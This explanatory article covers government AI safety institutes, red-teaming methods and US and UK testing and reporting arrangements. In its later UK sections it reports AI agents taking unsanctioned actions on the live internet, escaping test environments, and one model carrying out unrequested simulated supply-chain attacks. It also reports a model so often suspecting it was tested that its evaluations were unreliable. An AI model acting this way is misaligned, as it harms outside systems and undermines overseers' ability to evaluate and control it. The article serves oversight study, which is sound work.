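# Government AI safety institutes and developer red teaming: guidance, agreements and mandates

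## What red teaming is, what the institutes are, and how a practice becomes a duty

AI red teaming is the practice of making planned attacks on an AI system to find its weaknesses before release or before somebody exploits them. A red team might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or plant an instruction in a web page to hijack an assistant that reads it. An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed. Most institutes test models, publish advice and talk to developers. Very few can order a developer to do anything, so people still disagree about whether red teaming should become a legal duty and who would judge whether a company had done it properly.

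### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began using red teams against classified computer systems. In each case, the red side's job was to behave like an opponent. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) still treats this as the defining feature of red teaming in computer security, where the two sides agree on formal rules of engagement.

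AI developers borrowed the word and stretched it. In an executive order of October 2023 the White House applied it to any "structured testing effort" that looks for flaws and weak points in an AI system. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, pointed out how much this leaves open: which flaws, who looks for them and with what resources, who hears about the results. (Opponents of a mandate make the same looseness their complaint.)

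Red teaming varies widely in practice too, and a company could truthfully say it had red teamed its model after any one of the exercises described in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024). The paper was submitted to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards and does not regulate. Microsoft put 20 in-house specialists on GPT-4 and Bing, and later more than 50 in weekly rounds. OpenAI hired 50 outside experts, who spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, about 2,200 people had 50 minutes each for up to 21 tasks. RAND asked 14 cells of three researchers to plan a biological attack.

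### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and audits

A benchmark test gives a model a fixed list of questions and scores the answers by a fixed rule. For example, it might send 500 harmful requests and count how many the model refuses. When a model refuses a red teamer's request, the red teamer rewords it, invents a cover story and tries again. Software can now do the rewording, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on comparing the success rates of such attacks, notes that automation blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarking.

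The difference matters most for rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a hundred, 300 independent requests will all come back clean only about 5% of the time, so a clean result is decent evidence that the model's failure rate is lower than that. If the model fails once in 100,000 requests, the same test comes back clean 99.7% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence of a lower rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the boundary between these two situations falls as 1/n, where n is the number of questions. A tester therefore needs roughly ten times as many questions to support a claim of a failure rate ten times lower. Kaur's bound extends to red teams that adapt. Their evidence depends on how much better an attack succeeds against an unsafe system than against a safe one, so a method that draws harmful output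 from every model proves little about any of them.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do for a malicious user if it had no safeguards. Evaluators might use a version without refusals, so they don't have to get past any safeguards, and compare its ability to find mistakes in a laboratory procedure with that of virologists. RAND's exercise combined this kind of evaluation with red teaming. Its cells played attackers, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone, and eight specialists graded their plans. The internet-only cells gave RAND a baseline for estimating what the models added.

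An audit examines the developer as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on non-public information. An auditor might check whether a company really ran the biology exercise described in its safety report, and whether the managers who approved the release had seen the findings. Neither check requires prompting the model. Feffer and colleagues relay an older warning from security research that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they find. This matters for mandates because once a result decides whether a product ships, the developer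 has a reason to want a red team that reports few weaknesses.

In a design review, which is narrower than an audit, an outside body examines the plan for a red team exercise, before or after the exercise takes place, and judges whether the exercise could find what it was designed to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, lists "analysis of methodology" as a possible part of evaluations and audits.

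### What a red team design has to settle

A plan for a red-teaming exercise has seven parts: the threat, the scope, the testers' skill, their access to the model, their working time, the success criterion and the reporting method. Similar lists appear in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) and in Feffer and colleagues' question bank for planners.

The threat is an account of who might do harm and how. Ee and colleagues ask for a causal account of how a particular kind of actor could use a model's capability to cause a catastrophe. The scope defines which version of which system the team will attack, and which harms count. Testers' skills range from a conference visitor's to a biosecurity specialist's. Access ranges from the public chat window to a version without safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous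 help). Hours also vary widely: biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours on Anthropic's model Claude, 180 times the DEF CON allowance. Time limits also affect which harms testers look for. In one exercise that Feffer's group examined, testers who were short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, which leaves the harder kinds untested.

The success criterion defines what output counts as a model failure, such as a rude sentence or a protocol that an expert judges workable. How the results are reported determines who learns what. Of six well-known exercises in the same review, only three led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour.

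A developer might hire twenty biologists for forty hours each to try to get a workable recipe for a pathogen out of its public chatbot. If all of them fail, the result means that the safeguards held against people of this skill for this long. The model may still contain the recipe, and a new trick may extract it next month. If the same people spend the same hours on a version with no safeguards and also fail, the result is evidence that the model itself can't supply the recipe, so a later failure of the filters matters much less. "No tester succeeded" is true in both cases, so a regulator who receives only that summary cannot tell which test was run.

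There is experimental evidence that even smaller changes in instructions affect the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found thirteen ways in which the instructions to red teamers differ. It then took five real sets of instructions, rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacking model, which produced 22,500 attacks on five target models. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm", but 5.3% of the time when they named a specific physical harm, the manufacture of ricin, apparently because the explicit request set off refusals. A team given the ricin instructions would have reported a much safer model. Across the whole experiment, changing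 the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model.

The attackers in that experiment were language models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to people. The evidence that worked examples led to more successful attacks and definitions of harm led to fewer is weaker still, because those features came with the original templates and the researchers did not vary them separately. But Feffer and colleagues seem right to conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms that participants were never told to look for.

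Good planning also has limits. The Singapore Consensus reports that Claude 4.6 so often said it was probably being tested that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A reviewer who had approved the test plan in advance would have learned of this problem only afterwards.

### The institutes

The institutes date from the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety there, and 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Michelle Donelan's letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), explained that the government was turning an existing taskforce into a permanent institute. DSIT's *Introducing the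 AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from Britain's technology department, gave the institute three functions (evaluation, research and the exchange of information). It said the institute was "not a regulator" and would neither designate any system as safe nor be responsible for decisions to release one.

The United States launched an institute the same month. According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, Japan, Canada and the European Union came next, and South Korea and Singapore introduced theirs around the Seoul summit of May 2024. An international network of institutes first met in San Francisco that November. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) observed that the network's founding statement named no specific goals.

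The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and AISI abbreviates both names. The American institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a pivot away from "safety". The institute has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

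An institute can play five roles in red teaming. It can write methods for others to use, test models itself, review a developer's red team design, receive results from developers or other governments, and convene developers and governments. CAISI, the American institute, tests models itself, and said in May 2026 that it had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The NIST consortium is an example of convening. It grew to about 280 members, though FedScoop found no public record of what its meetings had achieved.

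A government can do well at one of these functions and do nothing on another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries, scores published red team results, arrangements for assessment before release and official guidance on methods separately. Early descriptions of the institutes leave out one of the functions, the review of developers' designs. It is not among the three functions DSIT lists. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from IAPS, the think tank where Ee and colleagues work, also omits it, grouping the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes under research, standards and cooperation.

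### Degrees of obligation

"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are too coarse for what governments actually ask of developers. Seven degrees are worth keeping apart.

| Degree | Who decides | What is open to checking | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | An institute writes it; each developer chooses whether to follow | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it | No legal penalty |
| Public pledge | The developer, often at a government's urging | Whether published conduct matches the pledge | Embarrassment |
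| Agreement with the state | Developer and institute negotiate | Whatever the agreement covers, such as a model before release | The institute loses access; no fine |
| Duty to disclose | The legislature, or the executive under existing law | Whether the developer reported, and truthfully | A penalty for silence or falsehood |
| Duty to test | The legislature; a regulator may fill in detail | Whether the tests took place and meet the law's wording | A penalty, or an order to test |
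| Duty to submit to review | The legislature; a regulator or approved reviewer judges | The red team design itself | A penalty, or an order to repeat the exercise |
| Bar on release | The legislature sets the condition; a regulator applies it | Whether the evidence meets the condition | The developer may not lawfully release the model |

Several of these degrees of obligation have applied to red teaming at once. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists voluntary codes in the United Kingdom and Canada, compulsory reporting in the United States under the executive order then in force, and a testing duty in the European Union's AI Act in its overview of the law as of 2024. Companies were still making voluntary pledges in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies signed commitments at the White House on internal evaluations, external audits and board oversight, as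 TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

A duty to disclose does not oblige a company to red team well. A company that gives five generalists an afternoon with the chat window, and reports exactly that, has fully complied. A duty to test goes further, but it can still leave the developer to choose all seven parts of the design, and the biologists' example shows how much depends on one of them. The quality of the exercise comes under legal pressure only when someone outside the company reviews the plan, and that reviewer needs to know what a good plan looks like.

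More compulsion does not always give an institute more knowledge. Under its voluntary agreements, CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards or none and can test them in classified settings, whereas a disclosure statute would give an institute a document. The weakness of the agreements is that improvements after the tests are, in CAISI's word, "voluntary", and a developer that dislikes the findings can release the model anyway.

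### Who could impose the duty

Most institutes cannot impose any of the last four degrees. IAPS describes the lack of regulatory powers as a defining trait of the first institutes. The exception is the European Union's AI Office, which, as Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out, has the task of enforcing the AI Act. Whether institutes should mandate red teaming is therefore partly a question for legislatures, which must decide whether to create a duty, which degree to choose, and which developers to bind.

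The other is what role the institute should play once a duty exists. It could write the method that the law refers to and leave enforcement to a regulator. It could review designs itself, if it has the staff. Or it could stay out of enforcement, on the theory that companies show more to an adviser than to an inspector. What developers now share voluntarily gives that theory some support. But an institute that depends on developers' goodwill for access has a reason to go easy on them, and IAPS reports that some critics already worry that closeness to industry may affect the institutes' impartiality.

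## United States, 2023 to January 2025: compulsory reporting of red team results

From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government had a legal basis for demanding red team results from the largest AI developers, but it had no power to tell them how to red team. This arrangement came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. Biden told NIST to write advice on red teaming methods and told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report their results. The drafters meant to link the advice to the reporting requirement, but the two were never linked.

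### Two tracks in one order

The order's definition of AI red-teaming is loose, partly because it is qualified by "often" and "most often". Under it, testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer, and is "most often" done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. A company's own engineers could satisfy the definition by testing a model they had built. The flaws it covers range from discriminatory outputs to unforeseen behaviour and misuse.

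The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to establish guidelines that would "enable" developers to conduct red team tests. NIST was also to help provide testing environments. No clause required developers to follow the guidelines or directed officials to make them mandatory later. The order did include such a plan for critical infrastructure. It directed officials to build NIST's general AI risk framework into safety guidelines for owners and operators, and then to take steps to make those guidelines mandatory.

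The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require red team results from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if it was good at refusing dangerous requests. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order also made companies report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days at its theoretical maximum speed to reach 10^26 operations.

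Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their red team results. Until NIST's guidance existed, they had to report any red team testing they had conducted in four areas: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Once it existed, they would have to report how their models performed in tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". In both cases, they also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives.

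The power to demand this information came from the Defense Production Act, which Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) describes as a Korean War-era law. The Act lets the president require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. These are strong powers for finding out what a company has done, but it is much less clear that they let the president make a company run a test it has chosen not to run. This may be part of why the order required reporting but not testing.

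### What a weak red team would have had to change

Suppose a company trains a model above the threshold and has five generalists test it through the chat window for an afternoon, and they find nothing dangerous. Under the first stage of the clause, the company only has to report that result and describe its safeguards. It doesn't have to hire a virologist, give testers a version without refusals, or repeat the tests after changing a filter. If it didn't test for self-replication, it has no result to report on that risk.

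If one of the five testers had extracted a workable protocol for a pathogen, the company would have had to report that result and any measures it had taken, but the reporting clause set no conditions for releasing the model.

The second stage is harder to interpret. The phrase "based on guidance developed by NIST" could mean that companies had to run tests that followed NIST's method, which would have indirectly made the advice mandatory. Or it might only identify which results to send, so that a company without any such tests had nothing to send. The second reading fits better with guidelines whose stated purpose was to "enable" testing. The ambiguity had no practical effect, because NIST's guidance stayed in draft and the Commerce Department later left the phrase out of its proposed rule.

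The duty could still have put some pressure on companies. An official comparing several companies' reports would notice if one had spent an afternoon testing for biological weapons risks and another had spent months, and might contact the first company. But because the duty covered only tests that a company had conducted, it also gave developers a reason to test less. A developer that barely looked for dangerous behaviour could send the government a clean report, while the one that looked hardest would have the most to report.

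### The proposed reporting rule

The Commerce Department had its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, collect the results. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September 2024, it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to replace this one-off survey with a standing rule.

The rule would have applied to any US company or person, and anyone located in the United States, who carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquired a computing cluster above a similar limit, or planned to do either within six months. They would have notified the Bureau by email every quarter. Because these notices would have covered plans, officials could have learned of a large model before its training began. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have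 had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to any follow-up. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order, including red team results and the measures a company had taken in response. They could also cover other subjects, which was the rule's best way of finding out how good a red team exercise was. Officials could have asked who the testers were, how many hours they had and which version of the model they attacked. The company that used five generalists for an afternoon would have had to disclose that. It would not have had to do anything more, because the Bureau proposed no power to reject a red team design or order a second exercise. The 14-day deadline for corrections applied to incomplete answers, so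 a complete answer about a poor test would not have needed correcting.

The Bureau justified the rule mainly by the needs of the defence industry. Officials wanted to know whether military suppliers could rely on these models, whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, and which dangerous capabilities an adversary might exploit. The Defense Production Act would have kept companies' answers confidential. Developers could have been candid at less risk, but outside researchers, who might have spotted a weak red team exercise, would not have seen the reports.

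Few companies would have felt any of this at first. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and noted that the minimum computing threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies comes to about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. For companies that spend vast sums on computing this is a trivial cost, so the expense of reporting was a weak argument against this particular rule. (An obligation to red team well would have cost far more.)

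Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, described the rule as not yet final, based on a copy from mid-November. The executive order behind the rule was revoked two months later, and no final rule appears to have followed.

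### The method that stayed a draft

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of NIST, was responsible for advising developers on red teaming. It published a first draft of its guidance in July 2024, around the order's deadline. A second draft followed on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft, US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, sets seven objectives, from identifying threats before training to publishing reports after release. Its advice on how to red team safeguards is detailed enough to identify the mistakes made by the company with five generalists.

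The institute's first recommendation is to give an adequately resourced team a fixed goal and see whether the team can misuse the model in realistic conditions. Testers often can't safely attempt the real harm, such as culturing a pathogen, so they work on a substitute task. The institute advises that the substitute be no harder than the real task, because otherwise a team could fail at it while a real attacker succeeded.

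Developers should pick testers for their ability to succeed, taking into account their expertise, their independence from the developer and any incentive to fail. The team should have a measure of success and some reward for reaching it. The developer should compare the team's skill, time and resources with those of the attacker it has in mind, and make up for any shortfall. If a criminal group might have six months to work on a model and the red team has two weeks, the developer could give the team deeper access to the model, or split a long task into pieces and test each one.

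The institute also wanted red teams to know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and suggested waiving terms of service and legal liability that might hold them back. It advised developers to consider every level of access an attacker could have, from a restricted interface to the model's code and weights, and to find the lowest level at which the team succeeds. It also suggested testing the model with and without safeguards, and considering another round of red teaming if the developer adds safeguards afterwards.

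The institute listed what a developer should record for each exercise: the risks, the goal, the testers' expertise, resources, access and time, a summary of the results, and the team's interpretation of them. This record would contain most of what an outsider needs to judge a red team's design. A short clause in the order requiring developers to include it in their compulsory reports would have given officials the information to review the design, even if they had no power to act on the review.

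But the institute's guidelines were voluntary, and it offered the practices in them as examples that organisations could adapt as they saw fit. It also warned that safeguards are often brittle, that methods for testing them are immature, and that a company may be unable to imitate a well-equipped attacker. These problems are a reasonable argument against writing the draft into law in 2024, but a weaker one against requiring companies to record what they did, since a record of who tested, for how long and with what access remains useful when methods change.

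The two tracks also differed somewhat in subject matter. The institute's draft covered only deliberate misuse, not accidental harm, although Biden's definition of red teaming included unforeseen behaviour and his reporting clause included self-replication. The draft therefore gave developers little guidance on testing whether a model would copy itself without being instructed to.

The institute took comments until 15 March 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, lists the document as a second public draft. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post, still calls it a draft in an update from March 2026. NIST seems never to have finalised it.

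### Testing by agreement

On 29 August 2024, while the Bureau was preparing its rule, the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models from both companies before and after release, study how to evaluate and reduce their risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The announcement does not mention any duty for the companies to accept the suggestions or any promise to show the institute their own red team plans.

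The first published test was of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the US and UK institutes both tested the model before release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests" of biology, cyber, software and safety. Most of the tests measured capabilities, but US AISI (2024) also tested how well the safeguards held, using a language model to grade the answers.

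A poor result on the safeguards would have had no legal consequence. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results four weeks later. The institutes tested the model and not the company's procedures, so a poor result would not have shown that Anthropic's own red team was poor. Someone would have had to read the design and results of Anthropic's red teaming to know whether the company had missed a problem or had found and accepted it.

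In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's model o1 that tested its capabilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Safeguards were not among these domains, so the evaluation provides very little information about how easily a malicious user could get o1 to use those capabilities.

By the end of 2024, one office in the Commerce Department had written advice on red team designs and run its own tests, and another had collected results. Neither was responsible for reviewing a developer's design, although together they had much of the knowledge needed to do so.

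### The end of the duty

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and five days after the institute published its second draft. CIO Dive reports that he called the requirement to submit safety tests harmful to innovation and overly burdensome.

The compulsory reporting requirement was the most fragile part of the arrangement because it depended on the president's support. Congress had given the president a general, discretionary power to gather information about industry but had not ordered anyone to collect red team results, and the new president chose not to use the power for this purpose. NIST's comment period, meanwhile, ran on into March, and the voluntary testing agreements could continue for as long as the companies and the institute wanted.

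Relying on an executive order let the government start quickly. The Bureau sent out its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, and a bill would probably have taken far longer to pass, if it passed at all. But relying on an order also weakened the reporting duty while it was in force. In the autumn of 2024, a proposed rule that might not survive the election gave a company little reason to build a permanent biosecurity team.

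The Defense Production Act still exists, and a future president could order another survey under it. The Trump administration took up pre-release testing again in 2026 with Executive Order 14409, but made participation voluntary for developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate.

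## United Kingdom: testing by agreement with developers

The British government set up AISI, hired specialists who could attack AI systems, and asked companies for access to their models. It never required developers to report their red team results, and AISI still has no legal power to see a model, read a company's red team plan or delay a release. Even so, its staff have tested unreleased models with the developers' help, while the officials who ran Biden's reporting scheme worked from documents.

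### What each side gives

The Indian Express reports that developers give AISI access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements. The arrangement dates from the institute's launch in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government announced that leading AI companies had agreed to partner with it (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The institute would test models before and after release.

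Early access to a finished product may be enough for measuring what a model can do, but testing safeguards takes more. A tester who attacks through a public chat window sees a refusal and often cannot tell whether the model declined by itself or a separate filter stepped in, so she doesn't know which of them to work on. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave its experts "non-public tooling and safeguard details". With that information, testers can attack one safeguard at a time and spend most of their hours on the weakest. It also puts them closer to an attacker who has spent months working out how the system fits together. (The American draft guidance recommended deeper access for the same reason.)

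In return, people with no stake in the product's launch tell the company about weaknesses while it can still fix them. The government gets early warning of what the models can do. In April 2026, two ministers drew on AISI's findings about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's model Mythos when they wrote to business leaders. They warned that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

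The company still decides what to do with a finding, and AISI has no penalty to apply if it does nothing.

Outsiders often cannot tell which developers are cooperating with AISI. In January 2026, a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models are being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers have been readier to talk about successes. In another Commons exchange, a minister praised AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Discretion probably helps AISI win the companies' trust, but it also lets a company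 refuse a voluntary test without public embarrassment, which is the only penalty for refusing.

### What changed at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with AISI on safeguards. Anthropic had let AISI and its American counterpart test several versions of a filter system before using them on Claude. The filters are separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The testers found several kinds of weakness. Anthropic fixed some individually, but one affected the whole design, and the company says it restructured the system in response.

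AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can act on websites, and in GPT-5. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and the internal policies that its monitoring system applied. AISI sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI says it responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and further training its filters on the kinds of request they had missed.

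These results are unusually concrete for a voluntary scheme, and they came from access that a reporting duty would not have provided. They are also an indirect test of the companies' own red teams. If an outside team finds a dozen more problems after a developer has finished its internal testing, that testing had gaps. This inference is weaker when the outside team starts on an early prototype, as sometimes happened here, because the developer may not have finished its own testing.

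The evidence is limited because the companies wrote the accounts of what they changed, and neither company published an outsider's measurement of how much harder its product had become to misuse. The closest substitute is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as another's. This suggests that determined developers can make misuse much more laborious. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from AISI's advice, since developers were also hiring their own specialists and learning from public research. AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a finished round of tests and fixes doesn't guarantee that a system is secure.

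### Principles for judging safeguards

In February 2025, AISI published a general method for this work, *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, with a template for developers to fill in. It focuses on how a developer can show that its safeguards are good enough, while the American draft guidance covered the whole management of misuse risk. AISI asks developers for five things.

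The developer first states what the safeguards have to achieve, including the misuse it wants to prevent, the people who might attempt it, and the assumptions behind its claim. This statement has to be more specific than "our chatbot is safe." For example, the developer might require that a person with a biology degree and no experience of attacking AI systems should not be able to get a workable protocol for a dangerous pathogen in a month of work.

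The developer then sets out its plan, which lists all the safeguards it relies on. Some work inside the system, such as trained refusals and filters. Others control access, such as checking who customers are or closing accounts. A third group keeps the other safeguards working, such as watching for new methods of attack and repairing the weaknesses they exploit. The developer explains how the safeguards together meet the requirement, and whether the failure of any one would make the rest fail.

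The developer next provides evidence, some of it from red teaming, and documents each exercise's set-up, results and limitations. AISI wants several kinds of evidence that don't all miss the same things. In the biology case, a developer could combine attacks by human experts with an automated check of how many dangerous requests the filters catch. The automated check alone would show how the filters handle familiar wording, but not what a patient attacker could do with unfamiliar wording.

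The developer also plans how often to repeat the tests after release, which events should trigger an extra round, and how to respond if the safeguards no longer meet the requirement. A new form of attack could invalidate earlier evidence even if the model has not changed.

Finally, the developer argues that its evidence and its plan for later tests are sufficient, and invites people, preferably including outsiders, to look for flaws in the argument. This is close to a design review. A reviewer can check whether the red team resembled the attacker the developer described.

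If a developer had five generalists test its safeguards for an afternoon but claimed the safeguards could keep out a biology graduate with a month to spare, the mismatch would be plain once it recorded on the form who had done the testing and for how long. The developer could instead claim only that its safeguards resist a casual user for an afternoon. Its testing would support that claim quite well, and AISI sets no minimum that would rule it out. Developers therefore still choose what to claim, although the principles make their claims easier to check.

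They have no legal force either. Their influence depends on AISI's position as a tester. A company that wants useful feedback has a reason to organise its evidence the way AISI's staff think about safeguards, and it can expect those staff to notice gaps in its argument if they get access. A buyer or a foreign government could also ask to see the completed template. But a developer that doesn't work with AISI has no obligation to fill it in or to explain why it hasn't.

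### An evaluation of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), in one experiment the researchers counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, against targets outside the scope of its task. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or a service to reach the people who rely on it. AISI ran the experiment entirely in simulation, using a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

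Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. An ordinary test of safeguards, in which a tester makes a harmful request and sees whether the model complies, could have missed this because these runs contained no harmful request.

AISI ran the tests with the filters off, so the result describes the model's tendencies and not the behaviour of the product that customers received. AISI would have had to repeat the runs with the filters on to measure how often the complete product would attempt such an attack, or how often the filters would stop it. The result is useful to developers because a company that knows its model tends to stray has a reason to build containment that works even when it does.

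AISI reported the figures on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began the release. Under the voluntary system, OpenAI did not have to wait for publication, and AISI had no say in whether a rate of 29.2% was acceptable.

### When the tester's own agents stray

In AISI's own tests of July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI later published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5, shortly after Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and breached outside organisations.

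Ten runs in 122 is about one in twelve. If that rate held and the runs were independent, 30 runs would have a better than 90% chance of including at least one unsanctioned action. A laboratory that tests agents this way therefore has to plan for them to misbehave.

This makes containment part of red team design. The plan has to specify which outside systems an agent can reach, who monitors it, what stops a run automatically, and whom the testers must tell if something escapes containment. Cutting the agent off from the internet is the safest choice, but it can spoil a test of how the agent behaves online, and a capable model may detect that its environment is artificial. The Astra experiment used a somewhat artificial environment for the sake of safety. No setup removes this conflict, so someone has to decide how much risk to other people's computers is acceptable for what a test could reveal.

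A company that makes this decision badly can expect questions from governments, but the position is more awkward when the government's own testers make it. AISI asks developers for models with weaker safeguards so that it can study them properly, and weaker safeguards can make an accident worse. Its credibility in advising others on containment depends partly on its own record. If it ever became a regulator, it would be judging companies for a kind of failure it had experienced itself. That is a reason to have an outside check on AISI's test plans as well as on companies' plans.

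AISI deserves credit for publishing its findings, but Parliament has had some difficulty questioning it. On 7 September, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had taken until that week to confirm a meeting requested in July. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, added that the date AISI offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. The dispute was minor, but at the time the committee was one of the few outside bodies able to ask how AISI worked.

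### Access lost and regained

Until the summer of 2026, AISI's access seemed secure. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been among "only a handful of organisations" able to use both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release. But the United States had already begun to treat such models as a national security matter, and that month it temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

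On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a restricted group of partners that did not include AISI. ITPro says this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. It also cites a Financial Times report that British officials feared a wider shift towards protectionism among American companies. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before, as LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* also reports.

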